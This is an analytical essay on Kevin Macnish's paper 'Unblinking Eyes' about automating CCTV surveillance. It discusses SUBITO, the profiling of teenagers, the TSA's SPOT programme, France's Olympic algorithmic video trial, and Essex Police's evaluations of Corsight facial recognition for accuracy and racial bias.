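# Kevin Macnish's "Unblinking Eyes": the ethics of automating camera surveillance

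## The paper's question: should people or computers watch the cameras?

In *Unblinking Eyes: The Ethics of Automating Surveillance* (2012), the philosopher Kevin Macnish asks whether people, computers, or a mixture of the two should watch closed-circuit television (CCTV). The paper appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, volume 14, issue 2, pages 151 to 167. Macnish favours a mixture, in which a computer sifts the camera images and a person decides what to do about what it finds. Much of the paper compares how well people and machines do the job, because Macnish thinks the effectiveness of surveillance is itself a moral question.

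Macnish was then at the University of Leeds. E-IR's *Author profile* describes him as a teaching fellow and consultant at the university's applied ethics centre. According to Brian Auten's *Just Intelligence, Just Surveillance and the Least Intrusive Standard*, he had previously been a pastor and a signals intelligence analyst at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications.

The paper takes its main technical example from SUBITO (Surveillance of Unattended Baggage and the Identification and Tracking of the Owner), a European research project that ran from January 2009 to October 2011. It cost about €3.9 million, of which the EU paid €2.6 million, according to TRIMIS's project record. Partners from six countries set out to build software that would spot an abandoned bag on ordinary CCTV, work out who had left it, and find where that person had gone. *The Engineer* reported at the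 time that engineers at Leeds were working on the part that has to distinguish innocent reasons for putting a bag down, such as going to buy a coffee, from sinister ones.

SUBITO also helped to pay for Macnish's research. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project's brief called for a "semi-automated, man-in-the-loop" system, so SUBITO had settled on keeping a person involved before Macnish argued for doing so. This is a reason to look closely at how he treats the alternatives, though it is not an objection to his argument.

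### Who filters and who decides

Macnish splits watching into two jobs, each of which could be done by a person or a computer. The first is to filter the images for the few that deserve attention, and the second is to decide what to do about them.

| Mode | Who filters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual surveillance | Operator | Operator |
| Partial automation | Computer | Operator |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer |

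The table omits one of the four possible ways to divide the two jobs between people and computers. Macnish mentions that people might do the filtering where equipment is very expensive, but he sets this case aside as uncommon. He also requires the person in a partly automated system to act while the event is happening. Someone who reviews the computer's decisions the next morning is an auditor, and the system still counts as fully automated.

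Any of these systems can flag someone who is not a target, which is a false positive, or fail to flag someone who is, which is a false negative.

### Why it matters morally whether surveillance works

Macnish's word for how well a system achieves its stated purpose is efficacy. His argument for treating it as a moral matter is short, and its steps are these:

1. Surveillance harms the people under it, if only by invading their privacy.
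2. Anyone who imposes a harm needs a benefit to justify it.
3. A system that cannot achieve its purpose brings no such benefit.
4. So a system that cannot achieve its purpose has no justification, and asking whether it works is part of asking whether it is right.

The opening premise holds for CCTV because hardly anyone who walks past a street camera has agreed to it in any serious sense. In *Just Surveillance* (2014), an article that develops the same line of thought, Macnish treats surveillance without consent as always doing some harm, though other considerations may outweigh it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, he calls surveillance itself an ethically neutral concept, but his example is of shoppers who consent, happily trading their data for a loyalty card.

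The third premise is weaker, and Macnish gives a difficult case for it. Suppose an airport installs SUBITO to catch terrorists, but all it ever does is help return lost children to their parents. The system has failed at its purpose but still done some good. Macnish leaves open whether that good would be enough to justify it.

Macnish borrows the idea from the just war tradition, which goes back at least to Augustine and deals with when a state may go to war and how it may fight. One traditional condition is a reasonable chance of success, since a hopeless war kills people for nothing. Macnish's doctoral thesis at Leeds, *Just surveillance?* (2013), uses the same tradition as a framework for judging surveillance in general.

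In the ethics of war, chance of success is usually a threshold, which a government meets if it has a decent prospect of winning. Macnish instead uses efficacy to rank systems. If two systems both do some harm, he considers the less effective one less ethical, other things being equal. The ranking is plausible, but manual and automated systems impose different harms on different people, so other things may not be equal, and the added harm could outweigh a small gain in efficacy. Macnish partly concedes this by discussing privacy and the separation between watcher and watched in their own right later in the paper.

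Judging surveillance by its efficacy invites the objection that a secret police force would score very well if its cameras found every dissident in the capital. Macnish answers this most clearly in the 2014 article, where chance of success is one of nine principles, seven governing the decision to use surveillance and two governing the methods. The others include a just cause, a proper intention and harm in proportion to the reason for it, and surveillance that satisfies one principle may still fail another. His example is Hewlett-Packard, which monitored employees' phone conversations to trace a leak. The company may have had a good enough reason, but if it had put the whole workforce under surveillance, the response could still have been disproportionate.

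That answers the objection but limits the comparison in *Unblinking Eyes*. Efficacy becomes necessary but not sufficient for justified surveillance, so the comparison only applies to systems whose purpose is already acceptable. For the secret police, the ranking reverses, because the people being watched are better off with bored and overworked operators.

### What an operator can take in

If the purpose of the surveillance is acceptable, the question is whether people or computers do the job better. Macnish first compares how much each can take in and interpret, which he calls processing capacity. The staffing figures he found for British towns are not encouraging.

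In Glasgow in 2007, eight operators watched 420 monitors, or roughly 50 each. Corby had two operators for up to 67 cameras in 2011, and Worcester had one person for up to 100 monitors. These figures come from a local newspaper, a council website and the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and some count cameras while others count monitors, so the towns can't be compared precisely. But in all three, one operator could have dozens of screens or cameras to watch. An operator who divided an hour equally among 100 screens would watch each for 36 seconds.

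Operators choose what to look at rather than dividing their time equally among the screens, and Macnish worries that they choose based on people's appearance. But even an operator with no prejudices would miss things, because of two well-documented limits on human vision. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something odd in a scene while attending closely to another part of it. An operator following a suspected pickpocket may not see a fight start a few metres away. Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change that happens during a brief interruption, such as a blink or the panning of a camera. Operators are prone to it because they switch between screens and move cameras around all day.

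Operators also get bored. For most of a shift nothing happens, and their attention drifts. This complicates staffing, because the same operator who is overloaded on a busy Saturday night loses focus on a quiet Tuesday. Hiring more people would help with the overload but not the boredom, and might make the boredom worse.

Macnish infers from staffing ratios and the psychology of attention that operators' errors are unsurprising. This is a modest and fair conclusion, but he does not say how many incidents they miss. *Advancements in Crowd-Monitoring System* (Ameen and Stone, 2023) reports that operators still each follow several cameras at once and lose attention as they tire.

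### What a computer could take in, in 2012

Macnish grants that a computer does not get bored or blink, but argues that its processing capacity is lower than a person's. He says that computers are slower than the human brain, but he gives no figures, and his argument depends little on this claim. He argues more convincingly that a computer can recognise only what its code allows.

Macnish gives the example of a programmer who tries to catch car thieves with a rule that sounds an alarm when someone bends down beside a car for a certain time. The rule catches some thieves, but the alarm also goes off for a man tying his shoelace, a woman stroking a dog, and anyone who has a coughing fit in a car park. The programmer can add exceptions, but each has to be written by hand, and Macnish doubts that any code could cover everything people do and why they do it. A human operator doesn't need a list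 of exceptions because they can use common sense.

SUBITO shows how well this described the technology of the day. Its engineers began with two rules from an earlier project. A bag was unattended if nobody stood within two metres of it, and abandoned if it stayed unattended for 30 seconds. In the test scenes the rules never raised the correct alarm, because some stranger was always close enough to the bag. So the engineers added an owner, defined as the person nearest to the bag when it first appeared, and counted the bag as unattended once the owner was more than two metres away. That worked better, but it would raise a false alarm whenever a friend minded the bag. They then added a method for inferring from people's movements who was with whom, so that anyone in the owner's group could mind it. The engineers were adding exceptions like Macnish's examples of shoelaces and dogs one at a time.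 The remaining errors involved pairs of people who had not shown enough sign of being together before one walked off.

The final evaluation, in October 2011, covered 15 staged sequences. According to CORDIS, the results were very good with a single person and a single bag, "not bad" in busier scenes, and poor in three fairly simple scenes with two people and one or two bags. The scoring was generous, because a trial counted as a success if at least one of the system's modules gave a correct output.

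### The forecast against the models of 2026

Macnish expected computers to get better at recognising basic behaviour. But he wrote that people's common sense showed a greater processing capacity than any computer had "or will likely have for the foreseeable future".

Fourteen years later, the reason he gave no longer holds. A current multimodal model (one that takes in pictures as well as text) learns from enormous quantities of images and language, so nobody has to write it a rule about bending. A user can ask it in plain words what the man beside the car is doing. The Leeds group's first plan for work after SUBITO was already to replace the hand-written rules with patterns that the software would learn from examples.

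*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which is evidence against the idea that computers lack ordinary sense. But when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The stricter score matters more for a camera system, which has to judge much the same scene thousands of times a day.

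Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests current models on seven kinds of visual task that people do easily, also finds consistent weaknesses. These results are close to the reverse of what Macnish expected. He thought computers were better at basic recognition and human operators at reading intentions, and he based his case for combining them on that division.

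None of these percentages carries over directly to a car park. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so their questions are not a random sample of everyday scenes. Street footage can also lack detail. SUBITO's engineers found that they usually couldn't detect objects more than 15 metres away because the resolution of standard surveillance cameras was too low. Cameras have improved since, but models and people can still interpret only what the camera has recorded.

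The models look weaker on video, which is closer to the real task. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive reasoning over still images and video. Its error analysis covers 24 models and 522 tasks, with 8,573 failed first attempts, or about two in three if every model tried every task. That total combines strong and weak models, so it is a poor guide to how the best ones perform. In 94% of the failures, models either misread something the scene showed or missed something it only implied. The analysis concludes that video "gives them more to miss" without making them worse at seeing. One common mistake on still images was to assume that two things that overlap in a flat picture are lined up in space, which could lead a model to conclude that a passer-by's hand is on a car door.

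The shoelace problem can be described as missing what a scene only implies. At CCTV resolution the lace itself may be invisible, and a viewer has to infer it from the way the man stops, puts one foot forward and looks down. So computers still have trouble with part of what Macnish called common sense, even though they no longer need a rule for every innocent reason to bend down. A second model would not be much of a safeguard, because on the tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

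## Profiling, false alarms and missed offenders

An operator with 50 screens has to choose whom to watch. Macnish's evidence on how operators choose comes mainly from one study by Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong. They observed 25 operators at three British sites for 592 hours between May 1995 and April 1996, and recorded 888 occasions when an operator singled out a target. In 711 of these, they could note a person's age, race, sex and appearance.

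*Unblinking Eyes* reports that teenagers made up 39% of the people the operators watched, but less than 15% of the UK population. Teenagers were 65% of those watched for "no obvious reason", but accounted for only 23% of the cases in which police went to the scene and 18% of arrests.

Macnish considers two innocent explanations. The areas may have had unusually many teenagers, and police often let teenagers off with a warning. He doubts that these explain the gap, and a rough calculation supports him. If the 39% refers to the 711 people with recorded details, the operators watched about 277 teenagers and 434 others. Police went out to 10 incidents involving teenagers and 33 involving others, which is about 4% and 8% of the people watched. A large local population of teenagers would explain why operators watched so many of them, but not why watching them led to police action about half as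 often. Leniency would explain the low share of arrests, but not the low share of call-outs. The arrest figure is also weak evidence, because police made arrests in only 12 incidents, so 18% may be two or three people.

Macnish himself later questions Norris and Armstrong's study. It was about 15 years old when he wrote, and covered three control rooms out of hundreds. All three belonged to local authorities, while private companies owned most of Britain's cameras. The government had put more than £208 million into over a thousand camera schemes between 1994 and 2003, and Macnish thinks operators may have become more professional as the industry grew. He adds that many of the problems the study found, which included racist language, had as much to do with the operators' relationship with the local police as with their own prejudice.

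Macnish seems to use the study inconsistently. He cites it against operators who work alone, but discounts it when he defends keeping an operator alongside the computer. The two uses are compatible if the study only has to show that overloaded operators can fall back on stereotypes, since three control rooms are enough to show that. But to rank manual surveillance below partial automation, he needs some idea of how often this happens. And if operators have become more professional since 1996, manual surveillance has improved too, so automation has less prejudice to remove.

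### Four cities of shoplifters

Even an accurate stereotype can be a bad way to choose targets. Macnish shows this with imaginary cities, each with 10,000 people, including 2,000 teenagers, where the authorities watch only teenagers for shoplifting. He assumes the surveillance catches every teenage shoplifter and that everybody knows the true figures.

| City | Shoplifters | Offenders missed | Innocent teenagers under suspicion |
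|---|---|---|---|
| Cleptopolis I | 5,000, including every teenager | 3,000 | 0 |
| Cleptopolis II | 2,001, including every teenager | 1 | 0 |
| Diebesstadt I | 1,100, all teenagers | 0 | 900 |
| Diebesstadt II | 1,999, all teenagers | 0 | 1 |

In both versions of Cleptopolis, every teenager steals, so the policy puts no innocent person under suspicion. But other people steal too, and in Cleptopolis I the policy misses most of the thieves. In Diebesstadt only teenagers steal, so the policy misses no thieves, but it treats innocent teenagers as suspects because others their age steal. Diebesstadt II has only one innocent teenager, and Macnish says the verdict there depends on how much weight that teenager's rights carry.

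In real cities, profiling both misses offenders and puts innocent people under suspicion. Macnish gives no numbers for this case, but suppose that 200 of the 2,000 teenagers shoplift, as do 400 of the 8,000 other residents. Teenagers would then be twice as likely as the others to shoplift (10% against 5%). Watching only teenagers would still miss two thirds of the shoplifters, and nine in ten of the people it put under suspicion would be innocent.

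If the cameras follow teenagers, the courts can end up convicting more of them, and the crime figures then seem to justify the policy. Software built on those figures can repeat the error. Macnish also suggests that some innocent teenagers might start stealing if everyone treats them as thieves, though he calls this speculative.

He concludes that there should be a presumption against group profiling, meaning the choice of whom to watch by membership of a group. Someone who wants to override it has to meet three conditions:

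1. A significant majority of the group deserve to be under surveillance.
2. The benefits are worth the stigma, the harassment and the other wrongs.
3. The surveillance is effective and warranted in the particular case.

Macnish admits that he doesn't know how large a "significant majority" is. In Diebesstadt I, 55% of teenagers steal, and it is unclear whether that is enough to meet his condition. The vagueness matters less for real groups, because it is hard to think of an age group, ethnic group or religion in which most members are criminals. The condition therefore comes close to banning profiling by such categories. Macnish's most likely exception is an aggressive gang whose members wear its insignia, since they have chosen to identify with it.

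### When behaviour stands in for a group

An alternative is behavioural profiling, choosing whom to watch by what they do. This seems fairer because people have more control over their actions than over their age or ethnicity, but Macnish finds two ways it can still single out a group.

British police need "reasonable grounds for suspicion" to stop and search someone, and they have searched people of certain ages and ethnic groups especially often. Officers may misread the habits of people unlike themselves, or they may decide whom to stop first and find the suspicious behaviour afterwards. "Suspicious" is vague enough to cover both cases, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which has happened.

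A precise definition removes that excuse but can have the same effect. A rule against standing around outside McDonald's with a hood up doesn't mention age, but most of the people who break it will be teenagers. Macnish gives the more extreme example of a rule that picks out everyone who goes to a certain religious building on a certain day. Every member of the religion may do that, and hardly anyone else, so profiling the behaviour is the same as profiling the group. It therefore makes more sense to judge a rule's fairness by whom it catches, and how many of them turn out to be targets, than by whether it mentions a group.

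### Counting errors

That check depends on who counts as a target. Suppose an airport security system flags a terrorist who is flying to visit his mother and has no plans to attack anything. This is a success if the system is meant to find any terrorist, but a false positive, though Macnish calls it a welcome one, if the system is meant to find people about to destroy an aircraft. Missing him would be a failure for the first system and the correct result for the second.

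It also matters when the error happens. Macnish imagines an airport that filters people in five stages:

1. Camera operators look for suspicious people.
2. They take a longer look at the ones they have picked out.
3. Staff on the ground watch those who still seem suspicious.
4. Staff take some of them aside for an interview.
5. They arrest or release each person they have interviewed.

Suppose the first stage picks out 1,000 innocent people and the second clears 500 of them. Those 500 are non-final false positives, because a later stage has corrected the mistake. They may have lost some privacy, but they probably never knew that anyone was watching. The harm is much greater at the fourth stage, where an innocent traveller loses time and is likely to feel harassed. If staff arrest an innocent person at the fifth stage, that person is a final false positive for the airport, though the courts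 may still correct the mistake.

Later stages can correct a false alarm, but nobody at those stages looks at a person the operators dismissed at the first stage, so nearly every false negative within a single system is final. Only a separate system, such as a baggage scanner, might still catch the offender. This is a reason for the early stages to flag more people. Macnish imagines that terrorists about to destroy a plane are found to walk at 60 metres a minute, slower than most other people. Software that flagged only that exact speed would miss a terrorist slowed further by a limp. It may be better to flag everyone who walks at 60 metres a minute or slower, and let an operator clear the extra innocent people before anybody approaches them.

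How readily a system should flag people depends on what follows an alert and how serious a miss would be. An operator's mistaken approval is more tolerable if it sends someone over to ask a few questions than if it fires a remote-controlled gun. Missing even one bomber is unacceptable, while missing a traveller without valid papers is much less serious. False alarms also take up staff time and make the real cases harder to find.

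### SPOT

Macnish applies this to Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). It put 3,000 officers in 161 airports to look for signs of stress, fear or deception in passengers' faces, body language and appearance. Between May 2004 and August 2008, an estimated 2 billion people passed the officers. They sent 151,943 of these people for further screening and interviewed 14,104, of whom 1,083 were arrested.

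If SPOT was meant to catch criminals as well as terrorists, the arrests count as successes. Macnish treats the interview as the last stage, so the final false positives are the 13,021 people (14,104 minus 1,083) who were interviewed but not arrested, or 92% of those interviewed. If SPOT was meant to catch only terrorists, all 14,104 were false positives, because none of the arrests was for terrorism.

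A footnote in the manuscript of *Unblinking Eyes* wrongly gives the number of people whom officers screened further but did not interview as 138,922, which is 151,943 minus 13,021. The correct figure is 137,839, because all 14,104 interviews should be subtracted. The error does not affect the rest of the argument.

Critics focused more on the people SPOT had missed. At least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through airports with SPOT officers, on a total of at least 23 occasions, and the officers caught none of them. Macnish thinks it unfair to call this a failure without knowing why these people were travelling. Someone travelling for an innocent reason has no particular reason to look afraid, so a programme that looks for fear shouldn't be expected to notice them. He blames TSA's description of its target, a person who "may pose a potential security risk", which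 allowed people to believe that SPOT would catch any terrorist who flew.

Macnish is too generous to SPOT when he says that it succeeded in recognising some ordinary criminals. Of those arrested, 39% were in the country illegally and 19% had outstanding warrants, but officers who interviewed 14,104 passengers at random would also have found some people like that. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether reading faces helped at all.

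The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed the evidence for SPOT. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies over 60 years, and found that people who try to detect deception from behaviour do no better than chance, or only slightly better. The available evidence did not support using SPOT's indicators to identify dangerous passengers. GAO reported that TSA had by then spent about $900 million on the programme, and advised it to limit future funding. TSA had a validation study from 2011, but GAO told Congress that problems with the study's methods limited its usefulness, and that variation in how often officers referred passengers raised further doubts. Stating SPOT's purpose more clearly would have made the programme easier to judge, but nervousness would have been no more reliable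 as a sign of terrorism.

### The French Olympic trial

SPOT relied on officers' observations at every stage. Around the time of the 2024 Paris Olympics, France tried using software for the first stage. A May 2023 law allowed algorithms to analyse live images from security cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software only raised alerts, so this was partial automation in Macnish's sense. The need was clear at the national railway, SNCF, which had about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators.

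The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP, the Paris police and the city of Cannes. Results varied widely by task. These are the main figures from the two transport companies during the Olympics:

| Operator and task | Alerts | False alarms | Useful alerts |
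|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, people in forbidden areas | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, dense crowds | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |

The companies judged usefulness differently. RATP's figure matches the number of cases its operators passed to the security control room, while SNCF counted objects that might deserve a check, such as luggage and gas bottles but not brooms.

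Detecting abandoned objects, the problem SUBITO had worked on, was among the hardest tasks. SNCF's software mistook station furniture for abandoned objects 94 times, and puddles, reflections and patches of light 35 times. It sometimes failed to detect owners who were sitting down or whose clothes matched the floor. It also could not tell one person from another, so a stranger who stopped next to an abandoned bag could prevent the alert. SUBITO's first rules had failed for the same reason. A 2026 model could probably distinguish a bench from a suitcase, but no model can detect an owner who is outside the camera's view.

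The software also sometimes classed people who were sitting or standing still as abandoned objects, and the committee mentions homeless people in particular. Although nobody had written a rule about homelessness, a rule about things that stay still in a station picked out homeless people, much as a rule about hoods picks out teenagers. An operator who looks at the image can correct the mistake before anyone at the scene acts on it.

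The software's performance on other tasks ranged from good to useless. The Paris police recorded 21 alerts for movement in the wrong direction during the Paralympics, none of them false. In early tests in Cannes, gun detection raised false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and missed some of the guns police officers were carrying. It improved later in the year, with better camera positions and settings. Software meant to detect people who had fallen over performed so badly that the police dropped it before the Games, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

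The committee separates two kinds of false positive, which supports Macnish's point about purpose. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as taking a puddle for a bag. An operational one is a correct detection that is of no use, such as an authorised worker on the tracks. Of SNCF's 102 correct detections of abandoned objects, 81 were cleaning equipment. The software's error rate over 270 alerts was 62% if its purpose was to find unattended objects, but 92% (249 alerts) if its purpose was to find objects worth an operator's attention.

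That is the same percentage as for SPOT's interviews, but a false alarm in France usually led an operator to look at a screen, while one at an American airport led to a passenger being interviewed. Macnish is right that the stage at which an error occurs can matter more than the error rate. But even minor errors become a burden when there are many of them. During the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days from 17 cameras, or about two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene.

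Much less is known about what the software missed. Counting false negatives requires someone to watch the same footage without the software's help. The committee repeatedly asked for this on at least a sample, but the operators rarely did it. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed cases for the cameras and times in question. Some of the low false alarm rates are also less impressive than they look, because operators had set the thresholds high to avoid being swamped with alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for detecting sudden crowd movements so high that it got no such alerts during the Olympics. Macnish, by contrast, advises accepting more false alarms early on to miss fewer real cases.

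The trial led to very few interventions. SNCF made three during the Olympics, all for people in forbidden areas, and one during the Paralympics, for an abandoned object. In Cannes, only one alert all year sent officers out, for a blunt katana won at a fairground stall. The committee attributes the low numbers partly to the exceptional police presence, since officers on the spot often already knew what the camera showed. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what the software would do in a thinly staffed station. The French Senate considered the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw a case for a longer trial.

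Parliament has since extended the trial twice. The original authorisation ran to March 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, recounts that a first attempt to extend it failed that April, when the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension was unrelated to the transport bill it was attached to. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to 2027. The security law known as RIPOST extends it to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on 14 August 2026.

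The new law also lets the police use the software outside events, around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. They may do so for up to three months at a time, renewable for as long as the threat lasts. Longer deployments could make the software work better, since the committee found that staff needed time to adjust it to each camera. They would also give operators time to measure what it misses. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed.

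## Prejudice written into software, and how the paper has been cited

If operators choose targets by stereotype, replacing them with a machine might seem fairer. The philosopher Emrys Westacott claimed in 2003 that machines can be fairer than people, using speeding tickets as an example. A driver's race, sex, class, age, appearance or manner may influence a police officer, but not a camera that measures the car's speed, reads the number plate and issues the ticket.

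In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish accepts that some machines may be free of prejudice but denies that all are, and he thinks Westacott saw this too. Speed cameras are an unusually easy case because they measure the offence itself, driving too fast. No camera can measure an intention to plant a bomb, so the designers of an airport system have to choose something visible to stand in for it, and prejudice can affect their choice.

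Macnish first replies that the people who write the code may be as prejudiced as any operator. Their values become part of how the system works, whether or not they realise it. A prejudice in the code also affects everyone the system watches, rather than only the people watched by one operator.

Even a programmer with no prejudices can produce prejudiced software, because programmers rely on other people's research, data and earlier code. Macnish imagines a programmer who has to describe how shoplifters behave in Cleptopolis I, where most of them are not teenagers. The programmer works from old footage, but the camera operators disliked teenagers and mostly filmed them, so the software recognises how teenagers steal. It catches only 40% of shoplifters, but may still look like a success. The footage contains few adult thieves, so testing the software on it would not reveal the problem. This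 argument applies even more directly to current software, which learns from examples.

### Bags, friends and strangers

Macnish's main example is SUBITO's method for inferring who is with whom. Jan Sochman and David Hogg based it on the Social Force Model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. The model treats pedestrians as if forces were pushing and pulling them. Sochman and Hogg's version has four:

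- People's destinations attract them.
- Members of the same group attract each other.
- Stationary objects repel people.
- People outside the group repel them too.

The software combines these forces to predict who is together. Roughly, if two people stay closer to each other than strangers would, they are probably companions.

Somebody has to set the strength of each force, and the right setting may depend on who is walking. In the research Macnish cites, pedestrians averaged 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. Men and women differed in average speed, partly because men tend to have longer strides and partly because of cultural factors such as dress. In Singapore, secondary school pupils walked slightly faster than adults, and elderly people much more slowly. Germans and Indians differed in how much personal space they needed in a dense crowd.

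If the settings suit middle-aged Western men, the software might recognise two Westerners as friends but classify two non-Westerners as strangers. If one of the non-Westerners then walked off and left a bag with the other, the system would report the bag as abandoned. Non-Western travellers would come under suspicion more often, even though nobody intended it. To address this, Macnish proposes including people of both sexes and of many cultures and ages when building the model, especially for a place like an airport.

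The software could also make the opposite error, which Macnish does not discuss. If strangers from some culture stand closer together than the software allows for, it could classify them as friends and fail to flag a bag that one of them has abandoned.

He also overlooks the same problem in his own example of the slow-walking terrorists. If the average walking speed in Riyadh is 65, a rule that flags anyone walking at 60 or slower would probably pick out far more people there than in Canada, and many elderly people in both places.

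Macnish is predicting a risk without error rates for different groups. He says in a footnote that he uses the software purely as an illustration and does not mean to criticise Sochman and Hogg, who designed it to work alongside an operator. His evidence on walking speeds is fairly direct, but he only infers that men and women, or old and young people, also differ in how much personal space they want. He quotes researchers who wrote in 2010 that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied empirically how groups of pedestrians move. To measure the effect, someone would have to film people from different backgrounds leaving bags with friends, and count the false alarms for each group. SUBITO's final evaluation was too small for that.

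### Prejudice that nobody intended

Macnish gives two reasons to think prejudice in software may be less bad than prejudice in an operator. The first is that unintended prejudice is arguably less insulting. If a system could recognise terrorists by their gait, and it picked out teenagers because they happened to walk the same way, he thinks this would not insult the teenagers.

Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues are more sceptical in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2016), a review of the academic debate. They doubt that the people affected by discrimination will find it more palatable just because it comes from data. Macnish's own discussion of shoplifting supports their view, since he says that a policy may leave innocent teenagers feeling stigmatised even if nobody intended it.

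The harm also goes beyond insult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. Bad matches led staff to confront customers, expel some of them and search an 11-year-old girl. The company had installed the software mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. A customer thrown out of a shop suffers much the same harm whether or not anyone involved was prejudiced.

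Macnish's argument also depends on the organisation not knowing that its software treats one group worse. Once it knows and carries on as before, it can no longer call the effect an accident.

His second, more practical reason is that a programmer can correct the code once and send the change to every camera, which might remove the prejudice "overnight", whereas prejudiced operators need retraining one by one. He allows that some prejudice in code may prove impossible to remove, and that the authorities would then have to weigh the benefits of surveillance against the harm again.

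### Two tests of the same software

British police have recently had to find out how easy such corrections are. Their live facial recognition software compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and raises an alert when the score for a match reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more people on the watchlist walk past unnoticed. Matching faces is a different task from recognising suspicious behaviour, so the error rates are a poor guide to those for detecting abandoned bags, but the difficulty of finding and removing a bias is similar.

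Essex Police began regularly using live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight in August 2024, and commissioned two independent studies of it. The first, by the University of Cambridge, led the force to pause deployments, according to its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025.

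The Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than those from other ethnic groups. It was also more likely to identify men than women.

The second study was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran the software on recordings from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which 401 actors, extras and police cadets each walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory mixed their photographs with about 180,000 police custody images.

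| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Conditions | Live police cameras, 2025 | Recordings from 2022 |
| Correct identifications at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Highest identification rates | Black participants, men | Black men (94%) |
| Was the ethnic difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |
| People matched to someone else | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3 at threshold 55, of whom 2 were Black |

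The Cambridge identification rate comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The gap between 51% and 89% is large for the same software at the same threshold. Some of the laboratory's conditions were favourable. It used good-quality photographs taken on the same day as the recordings, and it told participants not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. The Cambridge figure is probably a better guide to the identification rate from a police van in Essex.

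The studies' results differ less than their opposite conclusions about bias suggest. In both, the software recognised Black participants more often. In the laboratory study, the rates were 90.8% for Black and 87.6% for White participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the standard errors are also compatible with a gap of about seven percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that the software treats both groups equally. However, part of the gap may have arisen because more Black participants attended on the day with the highest identification rate.

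A higher rate of correct identification for Black offenders can still be a form of prejudice. If the software misses more White offenders, it has the same fault as the shoplifting policy in Cleptopolis. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that offenders who pass the cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black.

False alerts raise a different concern because they affect innocent people. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge sample were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The researchers considered this unlikely to be due to chance. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This suggests that ethnicity may have mattered, but six people is a very small sample.

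The laboratory's results are clearer at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 40, with the full watchlist of 180,000, the software raised false alerts on 10.2% of Black women's walks past the cameras and 0.2% of White women's. At 50, the differences between groups were still statistically significant. At that threshold, with a more realistic watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected about one false alert for every 375 Black women, and judged the software unfair. National police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000. At 55, there were only seven false alerts, involving three people, too few to compare the groups.

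### Correcting the software

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026, after asking Corsight to improve the software, taking scientific advice on the threshold, and settling on 55. According to Biometric Update, the force was already using this threshold when the Cambridge researchers found the bias. Keeping it may still be sensible, because the national police scientific adviser warned that a higher threshold risked missing dangerous offenders and that going below 50 would require an exceptional operational need. But any reduction in the bias has to come from Corsight's changes to the software, and the way to check them is to repeat the Cambridge test.

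Essex Police's account of the results is also too favourable. The force writes that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of four out of six in the Cambridge study, or with the laboratory's results at lower thresholds.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the company's figures for the new deployments, which covered 353,000 faces. Even if the figures are correct, they don't address the main Cambridge finding, about people the software fails to recognise. Essex Police also reports that its records show no disparity after an alert, but people the software misses never trigger one. The force does not routinely record the ethnic composition of its watchlists. Macnish warned about apparent successes like these deployments.

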